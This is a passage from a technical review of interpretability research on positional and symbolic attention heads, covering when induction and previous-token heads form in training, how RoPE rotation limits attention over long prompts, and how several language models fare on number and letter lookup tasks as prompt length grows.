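| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later over 99.9% | Follow the assignments |

The early strategy works because long chains tend to start near the top of the program. During the second phase, accuracy was over 90 per cent when the answer was on the first line and about 65 per cent when it was on the second. The answer to a one-hop program can be on any line, so the model learned these programs more slowly, although they need the fewest steps.

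Always taking the number from the first line resembles positional behaviour, and following variable names resembles symbolic behaviour. Wu and colleagues did not compute permutation scores, so this comparison concerns strategies, not individual heads. Urrutia and colleagues balanced where the answers appear, which removes the advantage of the first-line strategy. This may be why the letter model shows no comparable positional phase.

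Like Gur-Arieh and colleagues, Wu and colleagues used interchange interventions to trace the mechanisms. Their second program had a different number at the start of the chain. When the answer was on the first line, the number usually went straight to the last token in an early layer. This route still worked in over 80 per cent of cases at the end of training. For most other programs, the number moved along the chain of variables through later layers. The model had therefore kept its first strategy and added the general method.

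Repeating the test during training showed that the model trained on programs developed differently from the letter model. Its general mechanism appeared first on one-hop programs, then on two-hop programs, and later still, with weaker effects, on longer chains. This model followed names rather than distances, so a model that learns by content does not always learn all the hops at once.

The model also divided the hops differently among its heads. One head in the sixth layer, by Wu and colleagues' numbering, did most of the first hop, and a head in the next layer contributed to it. Three other heads shared the second and third hops, with one of them taking part in both. Having one head per layer makes it easier to assign a hop to a head but prevents heads in the same layer from sharing work in this way.

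The letter model's reliance on symbolic heads may also be partly due to the task combining each pair of letters into one token. In the programs, a variable and its value are separate tokens with an equals sign between them, so the model has to connect tokens two places apart. The letter task doesn't require this step. If "b" and "a" were separate tokens, the simplest solution would probably start with a positional head that connects them, much as a previous-token head does for induction.

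### Which kind appears first in language models

*A phase transition between positional and semantic learning in a solvable model* (2024) analyses a simplified attention layer that can use either position or meaning. The layer learns the positional solution when data is limited and switches to the semantic one above a certain amount of data. This theoretical result is about dataset size, so it doesn't establish which solution forms first within one training run.

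Li tracked when previous-token heads and induction behaviour appeared in two small language models, Pythia-160m and Pythia-410m, using 22 saved versions of each. In both models, the score of the head that became the previous-token head rose from 0.37 at step 512 to 0.95 at step 1,000. Induction behaviour followed within the same period, between about one and four billion tokens of training. This order is expected from the induction mechanism.

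The gap can be too short to measure. In a small model in *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026), heads of both types had negligible scores at step 120, just before the loss dropped. By step 200, the first layer contained previous-token heads and the second contained induction heads. Positional heads alone can also form in stages. In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026), all heads first focus on the most important positions and later specialise in different patterns. The number model also learns in stages, but it has only one head per layer, so its heads cannot compete within a layer.

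In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) tracked three larger models, each using about one billion parameters per token. The table shows how much text each model had been trained on at the first saved version that met each criterion.

| Model | At least 3 induction heads | At least 30 previous-token heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | about 6 billion tokens | about 6 billion tokens |
| OLMo 1B | 23 billion | 117 billion |
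| OLMoE 1B-7B | 20 billion | 20 billion |

In OLMo, induction heads seem to form before previous-token heads, but the criteria for when each kind has formed are too different to establish this. Induction can work with a single previous-token head, so three induction heads may appear long before there are 30 previous-token heads. In OLMoE, both kinds had already formed by the earliest available checkpoint, at 20 billion tokens.

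Xu also found that different heads act as induction heads at different points in training, which the small models of Urrutia and colleagues could hardly show. Xu's results compare the set of induction heads soon after they first appeared with the final set, and only about a third of the heads in either set were in both. In OLMoE, the two strongest early induction heads had lost the behaviour almost completely by the end of training, while other heads had acquired it. Heads that became attention sinks, by contrast, remained sinks. A study that followed only the heads that are pure in the finished model would miss those that behaved symbolically for a while and then stopped, so a study of larger models would have to score every head at every checkpoint.

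## Why positional heads fail sooner on longer sequences

The number model and the letter model both learned from prompts of 17 tokens. The letter model still finds the answer on much longer prompts, while the number model soon fails as length grows. Urrutia and colleagues attribute this to the geometry of the heads. Longer prompts can harm a head in two ways. The softmax divides attention among more tokens, which affects every head. The correct token's logit can also lose its lead over the others, which should affect positional heads at much shorter lengths.

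### Attention spreads out in every head

Suppose one of n tokens has a logit that exceeds all the others by g, and the others are equal. Its attention weight is

w = 1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−g))

| Lead g | 17 tokens | 100 tokens | 850 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

The target token keeps the largest logit throughout, but the other tokens together outweigh it because there are so many of them. For the target to keep half of the attention, its logit must exceed the others by 2.8 at 17 tokens, 4.6 at 100 and 6.7 at 850.

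Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, proved more generally that if the largest and smallest logits differ by at most δ, no attention weight can exceed e^δ/n. They also showed that in a transformer with a finite vocabulary, every head has a δ that holds at all sequence lengths. Each head's attention must therefore eventually spread out as sequences grow, however sharp it was in training.

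How soon this happens depends on δ. On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, δ averaged 5.7 across Gemma 2B's heads. At this length, a head with that value can give a single token at most about 7 per cent of its attention. The largest δ in any head was 14.8, which is enough for the head to give a single token almost all of its attention.

A model could counteract the spreading by multiplying its logits by a larger number on longer inputs. Veličković and colleagues propose a version of this as an ad hoc remedy, but warn that sharper attention makes errors worse whenever the wrong item has the largest logit.

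*Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models* (Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with the work on positional and symbolic heads, examines the effect on a whole model. It proves that a model's output probabilities are nearly the same for two prompts that end in the same token and differ in a small enough share of their tokens. This threshold depends on the model but not on prompt length. The theorem covers RoPE because rotation never makes a vector longer.

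The hard part of the proof is handling the causal mask. Changing the first token can strongly affect the next few, since they have few other tokens to attend to. Pasten and colleagues showed that this influence remains limited in a long prompt.

The theorem applies to both multi-hop tasks. Changing "k7" to "k2" in a letter prompt changes only one token, but it can change the correct answer. In a long enough prompt, the model must give almost the same output for both versions. The same holds for a number prompt in which only the target letter changes. Therefore, neither model can favor the correct answer by a clear margin at every length.

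The theorem does not give the length at which this becomes a problem, so Pasten and colleagues also ran experiments. In one, they asked models to continue a sequence of 190 zeros, then replaced a single zero at random. None of the models changed its prediction, but zero is arguably still the best prediction, so this is hardly an error. A test with 100 Python functions gives better evidence. Each function had a correct version and a version with a syntax error, and the two differed by one token. Llama 3 8B changed its answer in only 21 per cent of cases, and Microsoft's Phi-4 never did. Some of these failures may come from poor knowledge of Python syntax rather than the length of the prompt.

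The theorem no longer applies if the logits grow with the logarithm of the prompt's length. In Pasten and colleagues' experiments, this scaling made the models clearly more sensitive to small changes. It would also help a symbolic head whose target keeps a constant lead. A lead of 5 at 17 tokens would become 11.9 at 850 tokens, giving the target over 99 per cent of the attention. The scaling cannot help a head whose lead shrinks much faster than the logarithm grows, as Urrutia and colleagues expect of positional heads.

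### How large the lead can be

Urrutia and colleagues define a head's discrepancy at a given prompt length as the largest gap, over all inputs, between its largest and second-largest logits. If the discrepancy is zero, the head cannot single out a token. They derive upper bounds on the discrepancy for the heads they constructed for indexing and retrieval, each of which has one RoPE frequency θ and unit-length queries and keys.

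In the index head, the target's logit is 1, and a key t places away has logit cos(tθ). The target always has a neighbour at t = 1, so its logit exceeds the next-highest logit by at most 1 − cos θ.

The other part of the bound concerns more distant keys, which rotation can bring back to almost the same angle as the target. Take the n + 1 angles 0, θ, 2θ, …, nθ and divide the circle into n equal arcs. Two of the angles must lie in the same arc, so they differ by at most 2π/n. If they belong to the multiples a and b, a key |a − b| places from the target is within 2π/n of a whole number of turns. Because 1 − cos x is at most x²/2, the target's lead over that key is at most 2π²/n². Together,

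Δ_index(n) ≤ min(1 − cos θ, 2π²/n²)

In the retrieval head, the angle between neighbouring letters is ω, which is 2π divided by the number of letters. Rotation turns the keys further the further back they are, and it brings one of the two neighbouring letters closer to the query. Over n tokens this reduces the angle from ω to ω − nθ, which gives

Δ_retrieval(n) ≤ 1 − cos(ω − nθ)

Urrutia and colleagues plot both bounds using frequencies from their trained models, 0.8 radians per token for indexing and 0.0027 for retrieval with eight letters. The table gives the resulting values.

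| Prompt length | Bound for indexing | Bound for retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.068 | 0.261 |
| 100 | 0.0020 | 0.130 |

When prompts grow from 17 to 100 tokens, the bound falls by half for retrieval and by a factor of 35 for indexing. Without rotation, the retrieval bound would stay at 0.293 for prompts of any length.

Queries and keys with larger norms would increase these leads, but the index head would need a much larger increase than retrieval would. If the lead equals the bound, the index head's logits must be multiplied by 10 at 17 tokens and by 350 at 100 tokens to give the target twice the weight of its closest competitor. For retrieval, the factors are 2.7 and 5.3. Scaling the logits with the logarithm of the sequence length would increase them by a factor of only 1.6 between 17 and 100 tokens.

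### Problems with the bounds

The proof for indexing assumes that the target has a key at every distance up to n. A target in the middle of the prompt has keys only up to about n/2 places away, so the competitor the proof relies on may not exist.

The plotted frequency, θ = 0.8, gives a counterexample to the stated bound of 0.0020. Suppose the target is 50 places back in a prompt of 100 tokens. Its strongest competitor is 47 places from it, where the rotation is 37.6 radians, about 0.1 short of six full turns. The target's lead is therefore 0.0049, two and a half times the bound. A key 55 places from the target would come much closer to a full turn, but no key in this prompt is that far away.

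The correct bound is 2π²/M², where M, the distance from the target to the farther end of the prompt, replaces n. M is at least (n − 1)/2, so the constant can be about four times as large as stated, but the lead still shrinks with the square of the length. The correction matters little for the trained number model because its numbers stop at 16, so in a long prompt the target is always near the end and M is close to n.

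The paper's slightly inaccurate condition for a unique peak, mentioned earlier, does not affect the upper bound, which holds for any angle.

For retrieval, the bound describes an unfavourable prompt, in which the neighbouring letter is at the far end. A prompt without that letter there can give the target a larger lead. The formula therefore limits the lead guaranteed across all prompts, not the maximum over all inputs, which the definition requires.

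The choice of frequencies favours the letter model. Urrutia and colleagues say the plot uses the second layer of each model, but in their list of average frequencies, 0.0027 belongs to the letter model's third layer and is the slowest of all twelve. The second layer's frequency is 0.0115, which would bring the retrieval bound to zero at 68 tokens. The first layer's 0.0866 would do so at nine tokens, fewer than the training prompts contain, so that layer cannot be working as the construction does.

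For the number model, the same list gives a frequency of 0.866 instead of the plotted 0.8. The bound stays the same at nine or more tokens, where 2π²/n² is the smaller of the two terms, but the actual lead changes. At 17 tokens, a target in the middle leads by 0.007 with a frequency of 0.8 and by 0.024 with 0.866.

### Extending the prompts of the trained models

To test the prediction, Urrutia and colleagues added symbols in front of the original prompt. These additions don't change the path to the answer, and the model never has to attend to them. The letter model stayed above 90 per cent accuracy up to a length of 850, about 50 times the training length. The number model barely generalised to longer prompts.

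This test adds tokens in front of the original ones, which leaves the distances between the original tokens unchanged. Their first-layer attention logits for one another therefore stay the same, so any error must start with attention to the added tokens.

An index head with a frequency of 0.866 would be vulnerable to such tokens. A key 29 places from the target is within 0.02 radians of four full turns, and the target leads it by only 0.0002. No token is that far from the target in a 17-token prompt, but every prompt of 46 or more tokens has one, and it gets almost the same attention as the target. If it holds a different letter, the head cannot separate the letter to copy from the wrong one.

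The trained letter model does better on long sequences than its construction would. With a frequency of 0.0027, the retrieval bound reaches zero at about 291 tokens, because a key that far back with the neighbouring letter would match the query perfectly. Beyond this length the formula gives larger values again, but the competing key remains. The trained model is still accurate at almost three times that length, so its agreement with the theory is only qualitative. The plot of the bounds ends at 100 tokens and doesn't show this.

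One likely reason is that a head in the trained models has 64 frequencies rather than one. The listed values correspond to a weighted average over these, so some of the pairs that matter may rotate much more slowly than the average. The slowest pair turns by less than 6 degrees over 850 tokens. A wrong letter also aligns with the query at different distances for different frequencies, so it rarely aligns at every frequency at once.

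But additional frequencies could help the number model too. Suppose an index head adds a second frequency of 0.05 to the one of 0.866, and each contributes a logit of up to 1. The key 29 places from the target still nearly matches it at the fast frequency, but its logit from the slow frequency is 0.88 lower. The key with the next-highest total logit is seven places from the target, and its total is 0.085 lower than the target's, whether the sequence has 17 tokens or 100.

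The theorem therefore does not imply that a positional head with many frequencies must fail at these lengths. The number model may instead have failed because distances above 16 did not occur in training, so nothing pushed it to use its frequencies to lower the logits at 29 places. The letter model had no such training either, but its slow rotation makes distant keys resemble nearby ones. At 0.0027 radians per token, a key 100 places back has turned by only 15 degrees.

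Training the number model on prompts of varying length would distinguish between the two explanations. If it then became accurate at 100 tokens without more layers or larger vectors, the earlier failure would have come from the training data rather than a limit of positional heads.

### Three commercial models

Urrutia and colleagues also gave one-hop versions of the tasks to OpenAI's GPT 5.4 and GPT 5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. They switched reasoning off and gave each model an explanation of the rule, three worked examples and an instruction to reply with only the answer. The table shows the average accuracy over five runs.

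| Length | GPT 5.4, number | GPT 5.4, letter | GPT 5.5, number | GPT 5.5, letter | Sonnet 3.7, number | Sonnet 3.7, letter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.55 | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.92 |
| 16 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 0.56 | 0.95 | 0.34 | 0.89 |
| 32 | 0.45 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.96 | 0.15 | 0.88 |
| 100 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.86 |
| 200 | 0.08 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
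| 300 | 0.06 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.80 |

At 100 tokens, accuracy on the number task is 6 to 8 per cent, not far above the 4 per cent expected from guessing among 26 letters. Accuracy on the letter task is still 66 to 86 per cent at that length, but it also falls as sequences get longer. At 300 tokens, both GPT models get no more than half of the letter-task answers right.

The selection of models favours this result. Urrutia and colleagues required at least 85 per cent accuracy on the letter task at length 16, which excluded Qwen 3.6 Plus, GPT 4.1 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. They set no such requirement for the number task. GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 solve only about half or a third of the number prompts at that length, so their scores on longer prompts partly reflect difficulty with the task itself. GPT 5.4 provides the fairest comparison because it starts with nearly the same accuracy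 on both tasks. Its accuracy on the number task falls from 98 per cent at length 12 to 45 per cent at length 32, while its accuracy on the letter task rises slightly.

The models also had to answer with a single token, even on long prompts. This excluded newer Claude models, including Opus 4.6 and 4.7, because they wrote out their reasoning. The results therefore concern answers given in one step, and a model allowed to count token by token could do much better.

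In the commercial test, longer prompts also make the number task harder, because the model may have to count back 100 or 300 places. The letter task always requires finding one matching letter. In the experiment with the small models, the added symbols never changed how far back the answer was. One could test length alone in the same way, by keeping the number at 12 or below and adding letters at the front.

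Even GPT 5.4's sharp decline does not show that positional heads are responsible, because nobody outside the companies could score the heads or check which position encoding the models use. A model could fail because no head converts "87" into a distance of 87 places, rather than because a head finds the right distance but cannot focus on it.

The letter task may also depend on a previous-token head, if the model splits "k7" into two tokens. Claude Sonnet 3.7's score of 80 per cent at 300 tokens would then rely on a positional head that works well in a long prompt. Attending to the previous token is far easier than attending to a token whose distance changes from prompt to prompt.

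### Changing the speed of rotation

If rotation speed causes the failures, changing it should affect performance on long texts. Several earlier studies that Urrutia and colleagues cite changed it through the RoPE base, the constant that determines the range of frequencies. A larger base slows the rotations. Xiong and colleagues (2023) found that a larger base improves retrieval from long contexts, and Men and colleagues (2024) found that a smaller one makes it worse. Both results fit the idea that matching content over long distances needs slow rotation. But Liu and colleagues (2023) got better results after fine-tuning on long contexts with a smaller base.

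Another common method, position interpolation, divides all positions by a constant so that a longer text fits into the range used in training. This keeps slow pairs from reaching angles that did not occur in training, but it makes neighbouring positions harder to distinguish. For the index head with a frequency of 0.866, dividing positions by four reduces the lead over a neighbour from 0.35 to 0.02. A later method, YaRN, therefore changes the fast frequencies less than the slow ones.

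These methods are based on the idea that the limit depends on how designers set the frequencies. *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation* (2026) supports this view by calculating how large the base must be to keep positions coherent over a given length. It also derives a maximum base, and the range between the two values depends on the number of layers and the numerical precision.

### Failures of content matching

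*RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) describes two ways RoPE can fail on long texts. In a semantic reversal, one key has a higher logit than another for the same query at distance zero, but the order reverses when both keys move to another distance. In positional insensitivity, moving a key by one place hardly changes its logit.

Reversals and insensitivity are both visible in the logit table. In a reversal, one token's row has higher values than another's at some positions and lower values at others, as with "milk" and "tea" at a fast frequency in the earlier example. Insensitivity means adjacent cells in a row are nearly equal. Wu and colleagues compute such cells directly from the queries and keys of a normal run.

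They also prove that distinguishing neighbouring positions requires a sufficient share of fast frequencies, but that a larger share makes reversals more likely. The required share rises as the text gets longer. Under certain conditions, a given comparison between two keys must suffer from at least one of these problems beyond some length.

This is consistent with Urrutia and colleagues' claim that longer sequences put position and content in conflict. It also means that content matching holds up on longer sequences only if the head relies on slow frequencies. In a real model, a head that mixes fast and slow frequency pairs can lose its preference for the right token, just as a positional head can lose its preference for the right position.

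Wu and colleagues then measured both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 49 long-context task settings. Reasoning tasks were relatively more prone to reversals, while tasks that require finding one of several keys were relatively more prone to positional insensitivity. Ordinary retrieval requires precise information about position because the model must also read what stands next to the key. This is why the results only seem to be the opposite of what the letter task suggests, even though looking up a key is the typical symbolic task.

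The measurements only rank the tasks against each other, so they do not establish which weakness causes more errors on any one task. The rankings for the two models correlate at 0.66 but differ sharply on three tasks that ask for the element next to a given one. These tasks are the three most prone to reversals in Qwen but rank between 34th and 38th in Llama.

Changing the strength of the fast frequencies, or stopping their rotation, improved accuracy in about two thirds of the settings, by up to 20 percentage points for Qwen and 25 for Llama. Wu and colleagues chose the direction of the change from their measurements, but they tested several strengths on the same examples and reported the best result. This selection alone probably accounts for some of the improvement. A fair estimate would require testing the chosen strength on new examples.

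### Explanations that do not blame positional heads

*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) locates the failure in the attention sink. In training, the first token was always 16 places before the query. In the extension test, the added symbols put a different token first, much further away. If the number model relied on a sink more than the letter model did, losing it could contribute to the difference in accuracy. Comparing the attention on the first token before and after the extension would test this.

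Gopalakrishnan and colleagues attribute poor performance on longer sequences to RoPE's mixing of content and position. They trained models on texts of 1,024 tokens and measured their perplexity on book passages of up to 10,240 tokens. The RoPE models became much worse beyond the training length, and larger models deteriorated more than small ones. YaRN, with additional training on sequences of 4,096 tokens, prevented this only up to about that length. Models with PoPE, an encoding in which content cannot shift the preferred distance at any frequency, still performed well at up to 10,240 tokens without further training.

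In their account, the failure comes mainly from the lowest-frequency pairs, which symbolic heads use. Such a shift has little effect on these pairs until the text is longer than in training. The PoPE models also use the fastest frequencies more than the RoPE models do, so heavy use of fast rotation doesn't by itself prevent a model from handling longer texts.

The perplexity results are weaker evidence about indexing over long distances. Most words in a book are easier to predict from the preceding few sentences than from a passage 8,000 tokens earlier, so a model can keep a good perplexity by ignoring distant text. The number task requires more at long distances because the model has to pick out a single distant token.
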